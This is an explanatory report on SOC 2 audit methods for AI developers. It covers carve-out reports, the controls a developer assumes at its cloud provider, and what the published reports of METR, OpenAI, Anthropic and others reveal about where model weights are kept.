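The AICPA may renumber the criteria. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), published by the compliance software company Secureframe, reports that the AICPA's draft would move access controls from CC6 to CC5, system operations from CC7 to CC6, and change management from CC8 to CC7. The draft has 20 security criteria instead of 33 and adds a confidentiality criterion on disposing of data, which might cover part of Fernhill's second entry. Fitzgerald warns that the AICPA has published no official table matching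 old numbers to new ones. If the AICPA adopts the draft, Fernhill would have to update the middle column of its table, but its dependence on the provider would not change.

### Monitoring the provider

Listing a control doesn't show that the provider has it, so the developer also has to check. According to Baker Tilly's *AICPA changes to SOC 2*, the AICPA expected to see controls for monitoring subservice organizations after it updated its guide in 2015.

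graphgrc's *SOC2* reproduces some of the points of focus for CC9.2, the criterion on vendor risk. A company might set requirements for the scope of the service, each side's responsibilities, compliance and service levels. It might also make someone accountable for each vendor and assess vendors' risks periodically, including the risks from the vendors' own suppliers. In 2022 the AICPA added a point on vulnerabilities that arise from using vendors, according to Baker Tilly.

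According to the compliance software company Scytale, a company that excludes AWS must regularly obtain AWS's SOC 2 report, review the controls in it, especially the CUECs, and show its auditor that it has done so.

At Fernhill, the head of security is responsible for this work. Once a year, when the provider issues its report, they record the auditor's opinion, the period and the services covered, and then look for tested controls that match each of the eight entries. (The section "Checking the cloud provider's own report" describes how to do this.) The head of security also reviews the provider's CUECs, because each one that applies to Fernhill is a task somebody there should already be doing.

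The most important part is following up exceptions, cases where the provider's auditor found that a control had not worked. Suppose the auditor sampled 40 of the provider's engineers who had changed jobs and found that two had kept access to hosts for nine days too long, which is relevant to Fernhill's fourth entry. The head of security reads the provider's explanation in the report and asks the provider whether either engineer connected to hosts in Fernhill's region during those days. A hyperscaler may answer only in general terms. Fernhill can check its own log of key use, but a clean log would rule out theft through the key service but not someone reading memory on a host. The head of security then has to decide whether to accept the risk or reduce it, for example by moving to confidential computing, and record the reason. The next year's report will show whether the same control failed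 again.

Fernhill should also watch the provider's security notices between annual reports and obtain a bridge letter when the provider's report period ends before Fernhill's own. Cloudaware's *CC9.2 The entity assesses and manages risks associated with vendors* lists setting up communication protocols with vendors as a point of focus. For Fernhill, that could mean a monitored mailbox for the provider's incident notices, so they don't go unread at a former employee's address.

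### What the developer's auditor tests

A dated signature on the provider's report is weak evidence that Fernhill's monitoring suits the risk, or that anyone carried it out properly. According to Moss Adams, the AICPA's 2022 guidance on reviews by management calls for the auditor to understand the steps in the review, the thresholds that trigger a follow-up, and how the company investigates. The auditor then assesses whether the reviewer worked consistently, identified the right issues and dealt with them in time. If reviewers miss issues they should have found, the auditor may lack the evidence to conclude that the control worked, and may need to perform the review again.

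Fernhill's auditor could read the provider's report and list the exceptions independently. If the auditor finds the two engineers whose access was removed late and Fernhill's file doesn't mention them, Fernhill's control has failed, even though no one has accessed its weights. This test can detect a careless reading of the report, but not a weakness that the provider's auditor missed.

It is unclear how often auditors go this far. Giordano (2026), in *What auditors are testing in 2026 that they weren't in 2024*, wrote that three of the five auditors his consultancy works with now test CC9 by sampling, whereas clients used to need only a vendor list and a screenshot of an annual meeting.

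Yearly reviews also cause a timing problem. Suppose Fernhill's first Type 2 report covers January to June, but its head of security reviews the provider's report every November. The auditor has no review to test within the period. Moss Adams says the auditor might still be able to determine that the control continued to be suitably designed, or might note in the report that it operated outside the period. BDO lists factors to weigh, including the control's importance, its history and any changes in the company since. The easier solution is to hold a review between January and June, even if the provider's latest report is several months old by then.

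### How lists go wrong

Some lists are too general to check. For example, a customer couldn't show that "the provider maintains appropriate security" is false. A useful entry lets someone with the provider's report find a tested control that matches it, or establish that there isn't one. Fernhill's third entry meets that standard, since a reader can look for tests of isolation on accelerators and may not find any.

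Stating that the cloud provider keeps its customers' systems separate doesn't help an attacker, so management can't justify making that entry vague on security grounds. According to Moss Adams, the AICPA does let a company word its description to avoid helping attackers, as long as the wording doesn't omit or distort facts that matter to readers. An entry can also be too specific. If Fernhill assumed that the provider had guards at every door, but the provider used locked entry booths instead, the assumption would be wrong even though the doors were secure.

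Other lists cover only the building, with guards, badges, cameras and perhaps fire suppression, and leave out the computers. That made sense when a company rented space in a data center and installed its own servers, because the supplier provided only space, power and locks. A company that rents virtual machines gets much more from its provider. Limiting Fernhill's list to the building would keep the first two entries and drop the other six, including those that protect the weights while they are unencrypted in memory. The auditor also has to judge whether Fernhill's controls and the assumed ones would together meet CC6.1, and they would not if neither set included controls that keep customers apart.

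Some companies copy their lists of assumed controls from another company's report. Guides to writing the lists are easy to find, and Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, from the software company Strike Graph, gives step-by-step instructions for companies that use the carve-out method. A guide does no harm if a company uses it to work through its own system. Copying finished entries is riskier because they reflect the other company's suppliers and promises. Fernhill might assume that its provider protects backup tapes it doesn't use, while leaving out accelerators. Similar wording alone doesn't prove copying, since two customers of the same cloud provider depend on many of the same controls.

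A correct list can also go out of date. If Fernhill replaced its twenty virtual machines with a managed service in August, the provider would take over running the operating system, including patching it and controlling who can log in to it. The fourth and sixth entries would then be too narrow. If the change was significant and fell within a Type 2 period, the description would have to cover it under DC 9, which BDO paraphrases as requiring the relevant details of significant changes to the system and its controls. The report should then describe both arrangements and give the date of the change.

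## Reading the reports that AI organizations have issued

Most AI companies release their SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published its full report, which uses the carve-out method, on its website. METR doesn't develop models, so its report doesn't show how well any developer protects its model weights.

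METR's security matters to developers because some give it early access to their models. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI names METR among the independent laboratories that test its models. METR's most sensitive class of data comes from these developers and includes information about the performance, identity or even existence of unreleased models.

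### The auditor's opinion and its two conditions

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* covers the Production Inspect Action Platform, on which METR runs its tests. Staff submit a test, rented machines run it, a proxy service connects it to the model, and a web viewer shows the results. Insight Assurance, an audit firm in Tampa, Florida, examined only the security category, as of 1 August 2025, and signed its report on 16 December 2025. METR adds that its main internal service changed from an older tool, Vivaria, to Inspect Action after 1 August, so the platform may not yet have carried most of METR's tests on the date examined.

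In the "Scope" section near the start of its report, the auditor names AWS as METR's hosting provider and notes that METR needs complementary controls at AWS to keep its commitments. METR lists the types of controls it assumes AWS has, but not AWS's actual controls. The auditor then excludes AWS's services: "Our examination did not include the services provided by the subservice organization". It adds that it has not evaluated the design or operation of the assumed controls. The passage does not use the word "carve-out", so a reader has to recognize the method from the exclusion.

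Fragment, a software company that also rents from AWS, published a Type 2 report with nearly the same paragraph (Fragment, 2025), so the wording is probably standard rather than specific to METR.

In the opinion, the auditor concludes without conditions that METR's description presents the platform as METR had designed and implemented it on 1 August. The auditor also concludes that METR's controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its commitments, provided that those controls were working on 1 August and that AWS had in place the controls METR assumed.

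The condition about METR's own controls is there because the report is Type 1. For example, METR requires a departing employee's accounts to be closed within three days. The auditor's opinion on the design of this control would still be correct if staff had ignored the rule in July.

The condition about AWS comes from the carve-out method, so a broken lock at an AWS data center would not have made the opinion wrong either.

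METR's management attaches both conditions to its own assertion, so nobody who signed the document vouches that METR's controls worked on that day or that AWS had the controls METR assumed.

A Type 2 report removes the condition that the company's own controls operated effectively, because the auditor tests them. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025), on a suite of translation software, covers August to October 2024. Its final section includes the auditor's tests, while METR's lists only the controls. If a Type 2 report excludes AWS, its conclusion is still conditional on AWS's assumed controls operating effectively, and only the inclusive method would remove that condition.

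### Eleven AWS services and two assumed controls

METR lists eleven AWS services among the main infrastructure of its platform. It also lists two complementary subservice organization controls. AWS is to keep its data centers physically secure, which METR ties to criterion CC6.4, and to destroy the physical assets that host the platform, which METR ties to CC6.5.

The table below sets six of the services beside those two controls. Its third column is an inference from how such services usually work.

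| AWS service | METR's use of it | What only AWS can do | In METR's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 | Computing | Keep customers' virtual machines apart and patch the hosts beneath them | No |
| EKS | Managed Kubernetes, which starts and supervises programs across many machines | Run and patch the software that directs the cluster | No |
| S3 and DynamoDB | Storage and a database | Enforce permissions inside the service and destroy old disks | Only the destruction of disks |
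| IAM | Permission management | Enforce the permissions that METR sets | No |
| CloudWatch | Logging | Record events completely and protect the records | No |
| All of these | | Guard the buildings | Yes |

The other five services balance traffic, run small programs on demand, receive requests from other software, pass events between programs, and store the packaged software that METR deploys. METR's only assumptions about these services concern the buildings and the disks.

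Two passages in METR's description suggest that it depends on more outside controls than it lists. METR says it runs its production systems on a platform service partly to avoid configuring and monitoring a network. The platform puts a firewall around METR's programs and replaces any program that fails, even when the cause is faulty hardware. METR doesn't name the provider in that passage. If the provider is AWS, as the use of EKS suggests, the firewall belongs among the assumed controls. If it is another company, METR has not listed it as a subservice organization.

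More oddly, METR writes in the other passage that AWS designs and configures the architecture of METR's system within AWS. Customers usually do this themselves, and elsewhere METR describes managing its infrastructure with its own code, which a second person has to approve before it takes effect. The sentence is probably left over from a template. Read literally, it would give AWS a large responsibility that the list of assumed controls omits.

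AWS is also the only supplier that METR classes as a subservice organization. METR uses Auth0, an identity service, to manage access, and GitHub, a code hosting and review service, to approve changes that then go live automatically. METR could argue that Auth0 is only a vendor, since staff also need to connect through a private network. That argument is harder to make for GitHub, because someone who controlled the approval step could put their own code into production.

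### What METR does for itself

A short list of assumed controls could be adequate if METR's own controls covered the rest, so judging the list requires reading the control tables. METR lists 38 controls under CC6, the criteria on access, some more than once.

Many of METR's controls limit what a thief could get without help from inside AWS. METR encrypts stored customer data and data that crosses public networks. It restricts administrator rights, including those over encryption keys, to authorized staff. It also requires a second login factor or a cryptographic key, reviews access every quarter, segments its network and runs an intrusion detection system.

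Under CC6.4, on physical access, METR lists no control of its own and states that the criterion is AWS's responsibility. This agrees with the AICPA guidance that a criterion stays relevant when a third party meets it. Under CC6.5, METR lists four controls, including the destruction of its own electronic media, and assigns the rest of the criterion to AWS. It doesn't divide any other CC6 criterion this way. METR seems to have written an assumed control only where its own controls clearly didn't cover the whole criterion.

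METR has two controls for CC9.2, the criterion on vendor risk. It signs agreements with vendors that include security commitments, and it keeps a vendor management program with an inventory of critical vendors, requirements for them and a review at least once a year. The same program is listed under five other criteria, from risk assessment to control activities, so METR relies on it heavily.

The tables don't mention AWS's SOC 2 report, but METR states in the description that its management reviews the report annually or delegates the task. METR also claims to check through its daily operations that AWS's expected controls are working. The annual review is the better control, because daily use would reveal an outage at AWS but would be unlikely to reveal that an AWS engineer had too much access to a host. In a Type 1 report, the auditor can conclude that such a review is suitably designed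 but gives no opinion on how well METR carried it out.

### A fair reading of the short list

A report lists an assumed control when the company needs that control to meet its commitments. METR's commitments are modest. It undertakes to use certain measures, such as intrusion detection, vulnerability scans, encryption and incident procedures. Fernhill, the invented developer, promised a result, namely that only authorized people can read customers' documents. A company can keep a promise to scan its systems regularly even if AWS's host software has a flaw.

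The data also differ. METR doesn't list model weights among its categories of data, and some of its most sensitive material never reaches AWS in readable form. METR has used client-side encryption for partners' data, which means the owner encrypts a file before sending it to storage. For files encrypted this way, METR depends much less on AWS's storage and key services, but it still depends on the host whenever a program decrypts a file to use it.

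The list also doesn't limit what METR checks. Someone at METR who reads AWS's full SOC 2 report will see tests of much more than physical security and storage media.

Even so, the list looks too short for the system that METR describes. METR commits to keeping unauthorized users away from information they don't need, which depends on AWS to enforce permissions and isolate customers from one another. Criterion CC6.1 requires the same protection, but none of METR's eleven controls under it operates on the host.

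The auditor's opinion is conditional only on the AWS controls that METR listed, so omitting a control does not exclude failures of that control from the opinion. With two controls on the list, the auditor has concluded that METR's own controls, together with guarded buildings and destroyed disks, are enough. A shorter list therefore produces a stronger opinion on paper. If a flaw in AWS's host software exposed a partner's data, both conditions could still be satisfied, and the customer would have an opinion that appeared to cover the breach. Because reasonable assurance is less than a guarantee, one breach would not prove the auditor wrong, but it would show that METR's design depended on an AWS control missing from the list.

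For METR, this may be mostly a drafting error. The same two entries would be a more serious mistake in a developer's report on a platform that holds model weights, because weights in use are exposed to the part of AWS that the entries omit.

The August 2025 opinion covers a single date, so it could not reflect later security incidents at METR. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to paid model services in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. By METR's description, both incidents arose in areas that METR, not AWS, was responsible for. A Type 2 report covering those months might have included a failed test of the relevant controls. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) gives more detail than the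 control tables, such as the automatic escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, but it is METR's own account.

### OpenAI

On its *Trust Portal*, OpenAI announces a Type 2 SOC 2 report for 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Only users with an account can open it. The previous report covered January to June 2025, so there is no gap between the two periods.

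OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products in scope, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers, the API Platform (through which other companies build on OpenAI's models) and the coding assistant Codex. It lists no consumer ChatGPT plans or training clusters, though a list of products would be unlikely to include training clusters. OpenAI's auditor may have examined the storage that holds the model weights for the products in scope, but it is unknown whether the auditor examined the places where OpenAI keeps models before release.

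A customer who has OpenAI's SOC 2 report can't publish how it treats cloud providers, because OpenAI's terms treat the document as a trade secret and allow a company to use it only to evaluate OpenAI's services. These terms appear on the *SOC 2 Report* page of Salesforce, a business software company that offers its customers a copy of the January to June 2025 edition. In *Security measures*, part of its contract terms, OpenAI commits to hiring an outside auditor every year and providing summary details on reasonable request.

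A SOC 3 report would help, because the auditor normally mentions an excluded supplier in its public opinion. In June 2026, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page from a third-party tracker, listed a public SOC 3 report as available on the portal. OpenAI's own announcements on the portal concern only SOC 2, as does the list of accreditations in its *Security & privacy*. The tracker may be right, but its entry is weak evidence.

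The choice of method is therefore confidential, but readers can make a good guess. OpenAI (2026) lists its subprocessors, the companies that handle customers' data on its behalf, and names six cloud infrastructure providers: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, AWS and Cerebras. An inclusive report would need all six to cooperate, and some of them compete with OpenAI. The carve-out method is much more likely, at least for the hyperscalers.

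Azure was OpenAI's exclusive data center provider until January 2025, and OpenAI finalized its deal with Google that May, according to The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* links the change to a chip shortage, which forced OpenAI to release GPT-4.5 in stages in February 2025. OpenAI's last two SOC 2 reports cover the eighteen months after the exclusive arrangement ended. A customer with both reports could compare the suppliers listed in each and see whether OpenAI updated the controls it assumes its hosts have in place when it added hosts.

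### Anthropic

Anthropic states that it holds SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports for its commercial products, and it invites customers to request copies through its portal. It doesn't say there what period the reports cover, who the auditor was, or whether they use the carve-out or inclusive method. It also lists certificates under ISO 27001, for information security, and ISO 42001, for managing AI systems. Anthropic names Schellman as its ISO 42001 certifier, but that certification is separate from SOC 2 and doesn't identify the SOC 2 auditor.

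Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), dated 9 April 2026, concerns Claude for Enterprise and the Claude Developer Platform. According to its service description, both run inside Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", which ties them to the SOC 2 report. The description is limited to 200 words and reads as if Anthropic supplied it, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic claims than of anything Texas checked. It calls the environment Anthropic's and does not name the underlying cloud providers.

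Those names come from the subprocessor list. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' terms, captured the list on 21 July 2026. It includes Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure as cloud infrastructure for all products worldwide. An October capture, in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub-processors*, has the same three. Microsoft seems to be the newest, since users of the online forum Hacker News discussed its addition to a list that also included Google and Amazon.

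Anthropic's report, like OpenAI's, probably excludes the hyperscalers, but this is unconfirmed. The inclusive method would make more sense for the $11 billion data center campus that, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, AWS had opened for Anthropic's training and inference. Because Anthropic is the only customer there, the usual objection that AWS would have to accommodate a thousand customers' audit teams does not apply. No public document shows whether Anthropic asked to include AWS's controls at the site in its own report.

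### Google and Goodfire

Google develops the Gemini models and owns Google Cloud, so it can be both developer and host. When it serves Gemini from its own data centers, it hires the guards, maintains the servers and decides which researchers may read the weights. It then has no outside host to exclude from its SOC 2 report and doesn't need to list assumptions about one.

Google Cloud makes its SOC 3 report available on request through its Compliance Reports Manager. The report covers services that customers buy, so an outsider can't infer from it that the auditors examined the accounts where Google's researchers keep Gemini's weights. Google's arrangement also lacks a check that a carve-out creates, because Google has no separate customer with a stake in Gemini's weights. Fernhill, as a customer, has to read its provider's report every year and ask about the failures.

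Goodfire, a smaller company that studies the inner workings of AI models, shows what a developer could publish without revealing much. Its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports an audit with no exceptions and offers a SOC 3 report for anyone to download. If Goodfire excluded its cloud provider from the audit, "no exceptions" applies only to Goodfire's own controls. The announcement doesn't say whether it did, but readers can check the SOC 3 report.

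In the table, "confidential" marks a fact that a SOC 2 report must contain but that the company has not made public.

| Organization | Products or system in scope | Latest period | Cloud providers named | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Production Inspect Action Platform (published) | Type 1, as of 1 August 2025 (published) | AWS (published) | Carve-out (published) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, API Platform, Codex and other business products (published) | Type 2, 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 (published) | Six in its subprocessor list (published); those in the SOC 2 report (confidential) | Confidential, probably carve-out |
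| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude Developer Platform (published) | Type 2, dates confidential | Google Cloud, AWS and Azure in its subprocessor list (published); those in the SOC 2 report (confidential) | Confidential, probably carve-out |
| Google | Google Cloud services (published); Gemini's weights (unknown) | In the SOC 3 report, on request | Its own cloud (published) | No outside cloud host to exclude; any other exclusions should be in the SOC 3 report |
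| Goodfire | Not in its announcement | Type 2, dates not in its announcement | Not in its announcement | Unknown without the SOC 3 report |

### Where the weights are in 2026

No developer in the table publishes a list of the places where it keeps its weights. The subprocessor lists are the best substitute, but they concern privacy. Anthropic explains in an older copy of its *Subprocessor List* that the list covers third parties that help it process personal data. The test for a subservice organization is different, though a cloud host will usually meet both tests.

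A provider that runs a model on customers' prompts holds the model's weights, at least while running it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the hosts on their lists as "cloud infrastructure", which could mean running models or storing chat records. CoreWeave and Cerebras are unlikely to be listed for storing chat records, because their main business is supplying AI computing.

| Host | Where OpenAI lists it as processing customer data | Where Anthropic does |
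|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 23 countries | Worldwide |
| Google Cloud | Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, UK, US | Worldwide |
| AWS | US | Worldwide |
| Oracle | Brazil, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands, UK, US | Not listed |
| CoreWeave | Norway, Spain, Sweden, UK, US | Not listed |
| Cerebras | Canada, US | Not listed |

Both developers rent from all three hyperscalers, so a flaw in any one hyperscaler's host software could expose the weights of two competitors. OpenAI also needs to assume and monitor controls at three other hosts, which is more complicated than Fernhill's single list of eight entries. Each host has its own report period and hardware, and an entry on accelerator firmware that suits Azure may not suit Cerebras, which designs its own chips.

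A company may keep copies of its model weights outside the region where it promises to store data. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* states that the company stores customers' data in the United States but may route their traffic to Europe, Asia and Australia. Machines in those regions need the model to answer requests, so copies of the weights are presumably there too. A customer who reads only about data storage would not think to ask about those buildings.

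Less public information is available about training sites. A site that only trains models may never handle customer data, so it need not appear in a subprocessor list. Press reports provide some of the missing information. SiliconANGLE describes Anthropic's AWS campus and a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle has been building for OpenAI and that will hold 450,000 Nvidia accelerators at full capacity. A training cluster contains the newest weights, often months before any product uses them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published whether its SOC 2 report includes one.

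## Checking the cloud provider's own report

An AI developer's carve-out report contains an auditor's conclusion about the developer and a list of the controls that the developer assumed at its cloud provider. To learn whether an auditor found those controls in place, a customer needs the provider's own SOC 2 report. The developer needs it too, because its auditor will ask how it monitors the provider. Both check what the provider's report covers and for which dates, then look for a tested control that matches each assumed one.

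### Getting the report

Fernhill, the invented developer with eight assumed controls, can download its provider's report as a customer. AWS offers its reports through a portal called Artifact. Microsoft's help page *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* directs Azure customers to the Service Trust Portal.

A bank that buys Fernhill's service may have no account with the cloud provider, but it can ask Fernhill for a copy of the provider's report. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* on Azure opens with a notice that lets a company share the report with current and prospective customers if Azure is part of its service. The company has to explain in writing what Microsoft does for that service and keep a record of everyone who receives the report. Salesforce passes on AWS's SOC 2 report under AWS's confidentiality terms. Fraxion, a Microsoft customer, has posted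 the Azure report for October 2023 to September 2024 on its website, where outsiders can read it.

Secureframe's *Learning from the AWS SOC 2 Report* puts the AWS report at 185 pages, and the Azure report has more than 300. Section four of the Azure report takes up about 200 pages and lists the criteria, the controls, the auditor's tests and the results. Most of the matching happens there. Section five contains extra information from Microsoft that the auditor gives no opinion on, so a control that appears only there is untested.

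In *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL*, Fischer (2026) announced that AWS had released both reports in a format that software can read, which makes them easier to search. Fernhill could write a short program to pull out every control under CC6.4 and compare its wording with last year's. Someone would still have to judge whether each control does what Fernhill assumed.

### Opinion, criteria and exceptions

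Deloitte & Touche, Microsoft's auditor, signed an unqualified opinion on Azure on 8 November 2024, which means it accepted management's claims without reservation. It added a paragraph about Midnight Blizzard, a state-sponsored group that had stolen passwords and other secrets from Microsoft and gained access to source code. Some of the stolen material was relevant to the report. Microsoft told the auditor that it had replaced or otherwise dealt with the passwords and that the attackers could not have used their access to the code to change live systems. The auditor inspected certain lists of affected applications and found nothing to contradict this, but that is a weaker check than an investigation of its own. The summary at the front of the report gives the result only as "Unqualified", so someone who reads only the summary won't learn about the theft.

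The same summary reports three testing exceptions but doesn't identify them. Microsoft had five in the twelve months to March 2022 and four in the twelve months to September 2023, and the auditor's opinion was unqualified both times. The fall from five to three is weak evidence of improvement, since the auditor may have changed its tests and one exception can be much worse than another. Fernhill's head of security has to find each exception in section four and see which criterion it falls under. A missed review of engineers' access to hosts would directly affect Fernhill's fourth entry, but a late backup test would not affect any of the eight entries.

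The categories in the two reports also have to match. Fernhill's report covers security and confidentiality. AWS's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and Microsoft's covers security, availability, processing integrity and confidentiality. But in a footnote, Microsoft's auditor limits the criteria for the data centers to security and availability. This doesn't affect Fernhill, because its entries on buildings and disks rest on CC6.4 and CC6.5, which are security criteria. A developer that had tied an assumption about data center staff to a confidentiality criterion would find no matching conclusion in Microsoft's report.

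### Accelerators and model-hosting services

AWS's SOC reports covered 183 services in fall 2024 (AWS, *Fall 2024 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports now available*, 2024), 185 in fall 2025 (Jain, Murphy and Samuel, *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*, 2025) and 188 in spring 2026 (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*, 2026). The total matters less than whether the list includes the few services that handle the weights. If Fernhill used AWS, those would be S3 for storage, KMS for keys and EC2 for virtual machines. All three are in AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), which covers the year to 30 September 2024 and is posted on the support site of CloudSense, a software company.

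In that report, AWS describes EC2 as offering virtual machines in many hardware configurations and does not mention accelerators. But AWS says on its page of services in scope that generally available features of a listed service are in scope unless it specifically excludes them. Machines with accelerators are a type of EC2 instance, so they are presumably in scope.

But AWS adds that auditors review and test such features at the next assessment opportunity. If AWS launches a machine with a new chip in May 2026, the machine is in scope immediately, even though auditors may not have examined it yet. An auditor's sample of EC2 hosts may also include none with accelerators. Fernhill therefore has to read the tests to find out whether anyone checked that the provider clears a chip's memory between customers, because being "in scope" isn't evidence of that.

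Google Cloud's list doesn't name accelerators either, and its page has no comparable rule for features. Google issues separate reports for a few products, including Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole physical servers. These reports come out only once or twice a year, and customers must request them from Google's sales or support staff. A developer that moved its model from ordinary virtual machines to a product with its own report could be checking the wrong one.

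AWS and Google both include managed services for running models in their SOC 2 scope. AWS lists SageMaker, which customers use to train and host their own models, but excludes some features, such as sending work to outside contractors. Google lists its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. For Azure, Microsoft refers readers to the SOC 2 report and to a list of cloud services in audit scope.

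### Regions and new AI data centers

Providers list the locations a report covers by region, which is a group of data centers in one area, rather than by building. Fernhill has to check that the report covers every region that holds a copy of its weights, including any it uses only when the main one is busy.

A region can be in scope for only part of the period a report covers. In AWS's 2024 report, the Calgary and Tel Aviv regions have an effective date of 15 February 2024. A developer storing model weights in Calgary would find the region listed, but the auditor's conclusion would cover it for only 229 of the period's 366 days.

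AWS adds new regions to its SOC 2 report at the next available review cycle. If it opened a region on 1 April 2026, the day after the spring period ended, the earliest report that could include the region would cover the period to 30 September and appear in late November. Developers could use the region for almost eight months before they could read an auditor's conclusion about it. AWS has a separate SOC 2 report for its European Sovereign Cloud, and a developer that puts a copy of its model there needs that report instead of the main one.

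A provider may build one of the largest AI data centers for a single developer, which raises the question of whether the provider's report covers it. AWS can include such a site. Its 2024 report lists three "Dedicated Local Zones", in India, Singapore and the United States, and notes that some customers may not be able to use them. The campus that AWS has opened for Anthropic could be listed in a similar way or as part of an ordinary region. SiliconANGLE reported the opening in 2025, so the 2024 report doesn't show which. AWS publishes its current SOC 3 report, where a reader can look up the regions, but the reader would still have to learn from AWS or Anthropic which region the campus belongs to. A developer in Anthropic's position should get that answer in writing.

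### Suppliers behind the provider

A hyperscaler has suppliers too, which may include a landlord that leases it a building or a smaller cloud company that rents it accelerators. If the hyperscaler's report excludes a supplier's controls, Fernhill's assumption that the doors are guarded depends on that supplier.

In the Azure report, Microsoft describes a network of "Microsoft and third-party managed datacenters", but the summary at the front gives "N/A" for subservice providers, as do the 2021–22 and 2022–23 editions. Third parties evidently still manage some of the sites. EU Cloud CoC (2026) uses almost the same description in its verification of Microsoft under a European data protection code for cloud providers. Two of the regions on Azure's list are named after Jio, an Indian telecom group, which suggests that a partner supplies the buildings there.

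"N/A" can still be correct, because a landlord is a subservice organization only if Microsoft needs the landlord's controls to keep its commitments. If Microsoft posts its own guards, locks its own rooms and reviews its own entry records in a leased building, a failure of the landlord's security need not expose the servers. Microsoft's auditor may also have tested the controls at these sites directly. However, "managed" suggests that the third parties do more than provide space, so a reader should check whether the physical access tests in section four include third-party sites.

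AWS's public report shows another way to leave a supplier out. Its service list excludes parts of some services, such as content delivery from equipment that AWS calls embedded points of presence, or work by outside contractors. These exclusions narrow the system the report covers, so AWS doesn't have to name a subservice organization or list the controls it assumes the supplier has. None of them seems to affect model weights, but a similar exclusion for EC2 machines in a partner's data center would matter a great deal to an AI developer.

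In the worst case, four companies stand between a bank and the door of the room that holds the weights:

| Whose report | What its auditor tests | What it could leave to the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | Its engineers' logins, its key permissions, its serving software | The eight assumed controls |
| The hyperscaler | Its own host software, staff access and key service | Hosts and buildings at a smaller GPU cloud it rents from |
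| The GPU cloud | The hosts in its cluster | Guards and entry records in a leased building |
| The landlord | Guards, locks and entry records | Possibly a security contractor |

No published document shows a chain this long for any developer's weights. Judging by its reports, Azure's chain stops at Microsoft, so ANS, the British IT company that names Azure as its subservice organization, has a chain of two reports. But each additional link adds another confidential report covering its own period, and the bank has a contract only with Fernhill.

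### Fernhill's eight entries against a provider's report

For each of its eight entries, Fernhill looks up the criterion in section four of the provider's report and reads the controls there. It marks the entry "found" if the provider describes a control that does what Fernhill assumed, for the right services and regions, "partly found" if the description is vaguer or narrower than the assumption, and "absent" if the provider describes no such control.

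Readers can try this method on AWS's public 2024 SOC 3 report. The report lists no tests, so "found" means only that AWS describes the control.

| Entry | What AWS describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical entry | Physical controls against unauthorized access, without details | Partly found |
| 2. Destruction of media | Wiping virtual disks before reuse, and decommissioning old storage devices by a US government guideline before they leave AWS's control | Found |
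| 3. Isolation between customers | Separation of memory and processors on shared hosts, with no mention of accelerators | Partly found |
| 4. Provider staff's access to hosts | Restricting internal access and monitoring access to systems that hold customer content, without details on reviewing or removing engineers' rights | Partly found |
| 5. Encryption keys | No tools that let staff extract keys, and approval by several people for changes to the key hardware | Found |
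| 6. Changes to host software and firmware | Only a reference to change management controls | Absent |
| 7. Monitoring | A security team that monitors systems and tracks events, without singling out hosts | Partly found |
| 8. Notice of incidents | Notifying affected customers as law or contract requires, without a deadline | Partly found |

Two of the eight entries are found, five are partly found and one is absent, mostly because a SOC 3 report is short. For physical security and change management, AWS refers readers to "Section III of this report", which the SOC 3 report doesn't contain. AWS probably copied the phrase from its SOC 2 report, which should have enough detail to upgrade the first, fourth, sixth and seventh entries.

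The provider's full report is less likely to cover the accelerator parts of the third and sixth entries. If it covers isolation only for memory and processors, and changes only for host software, Fernhill will have found no controls for the accelerators themselves and should record both entries as partly found. Rewriting the entries to match the report would make the list tidier, but Fernhill's weights would still depend on the missing controls.

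The eighth entry is a weak match because Fernhill wants a fixed notification deadline, which only its contract can provide. In the procedure AWS describes, engineers determine, "to the extent possible", whether someone had improper access to customer content, and security and legal managers then decide whether AWS must notify anyone.

### The last 92 days of the year

Suppose Fernhill's next Type 2 report covers 1 January to 31 December 2026. AWS issues SOC 2 reports for the twelve months ending 31 March and 30 September, generally nine to ten weeks after each period ends. Microsoft uses the same two dates for Azure and issues its reports after about six weeks. If Fernhill's auditor finishes in February 2027, the latest report from either provider will run to 30 September 2026. It will cover the first 273 days of Fernhill's period and leave out the last 92, from October to December.

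Google Cloud's SOC 3 reports cover periods ending on 31 January, 30 April, 31 July and 31 October. Its SOC 2 reports presumably follow the same schedule.

| Provider | Latest period available in February 2027 | Days of Fernhill's year left over | Period that covers them | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | 92 | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 | Late May 2027 |
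| Azure | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | 92 | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
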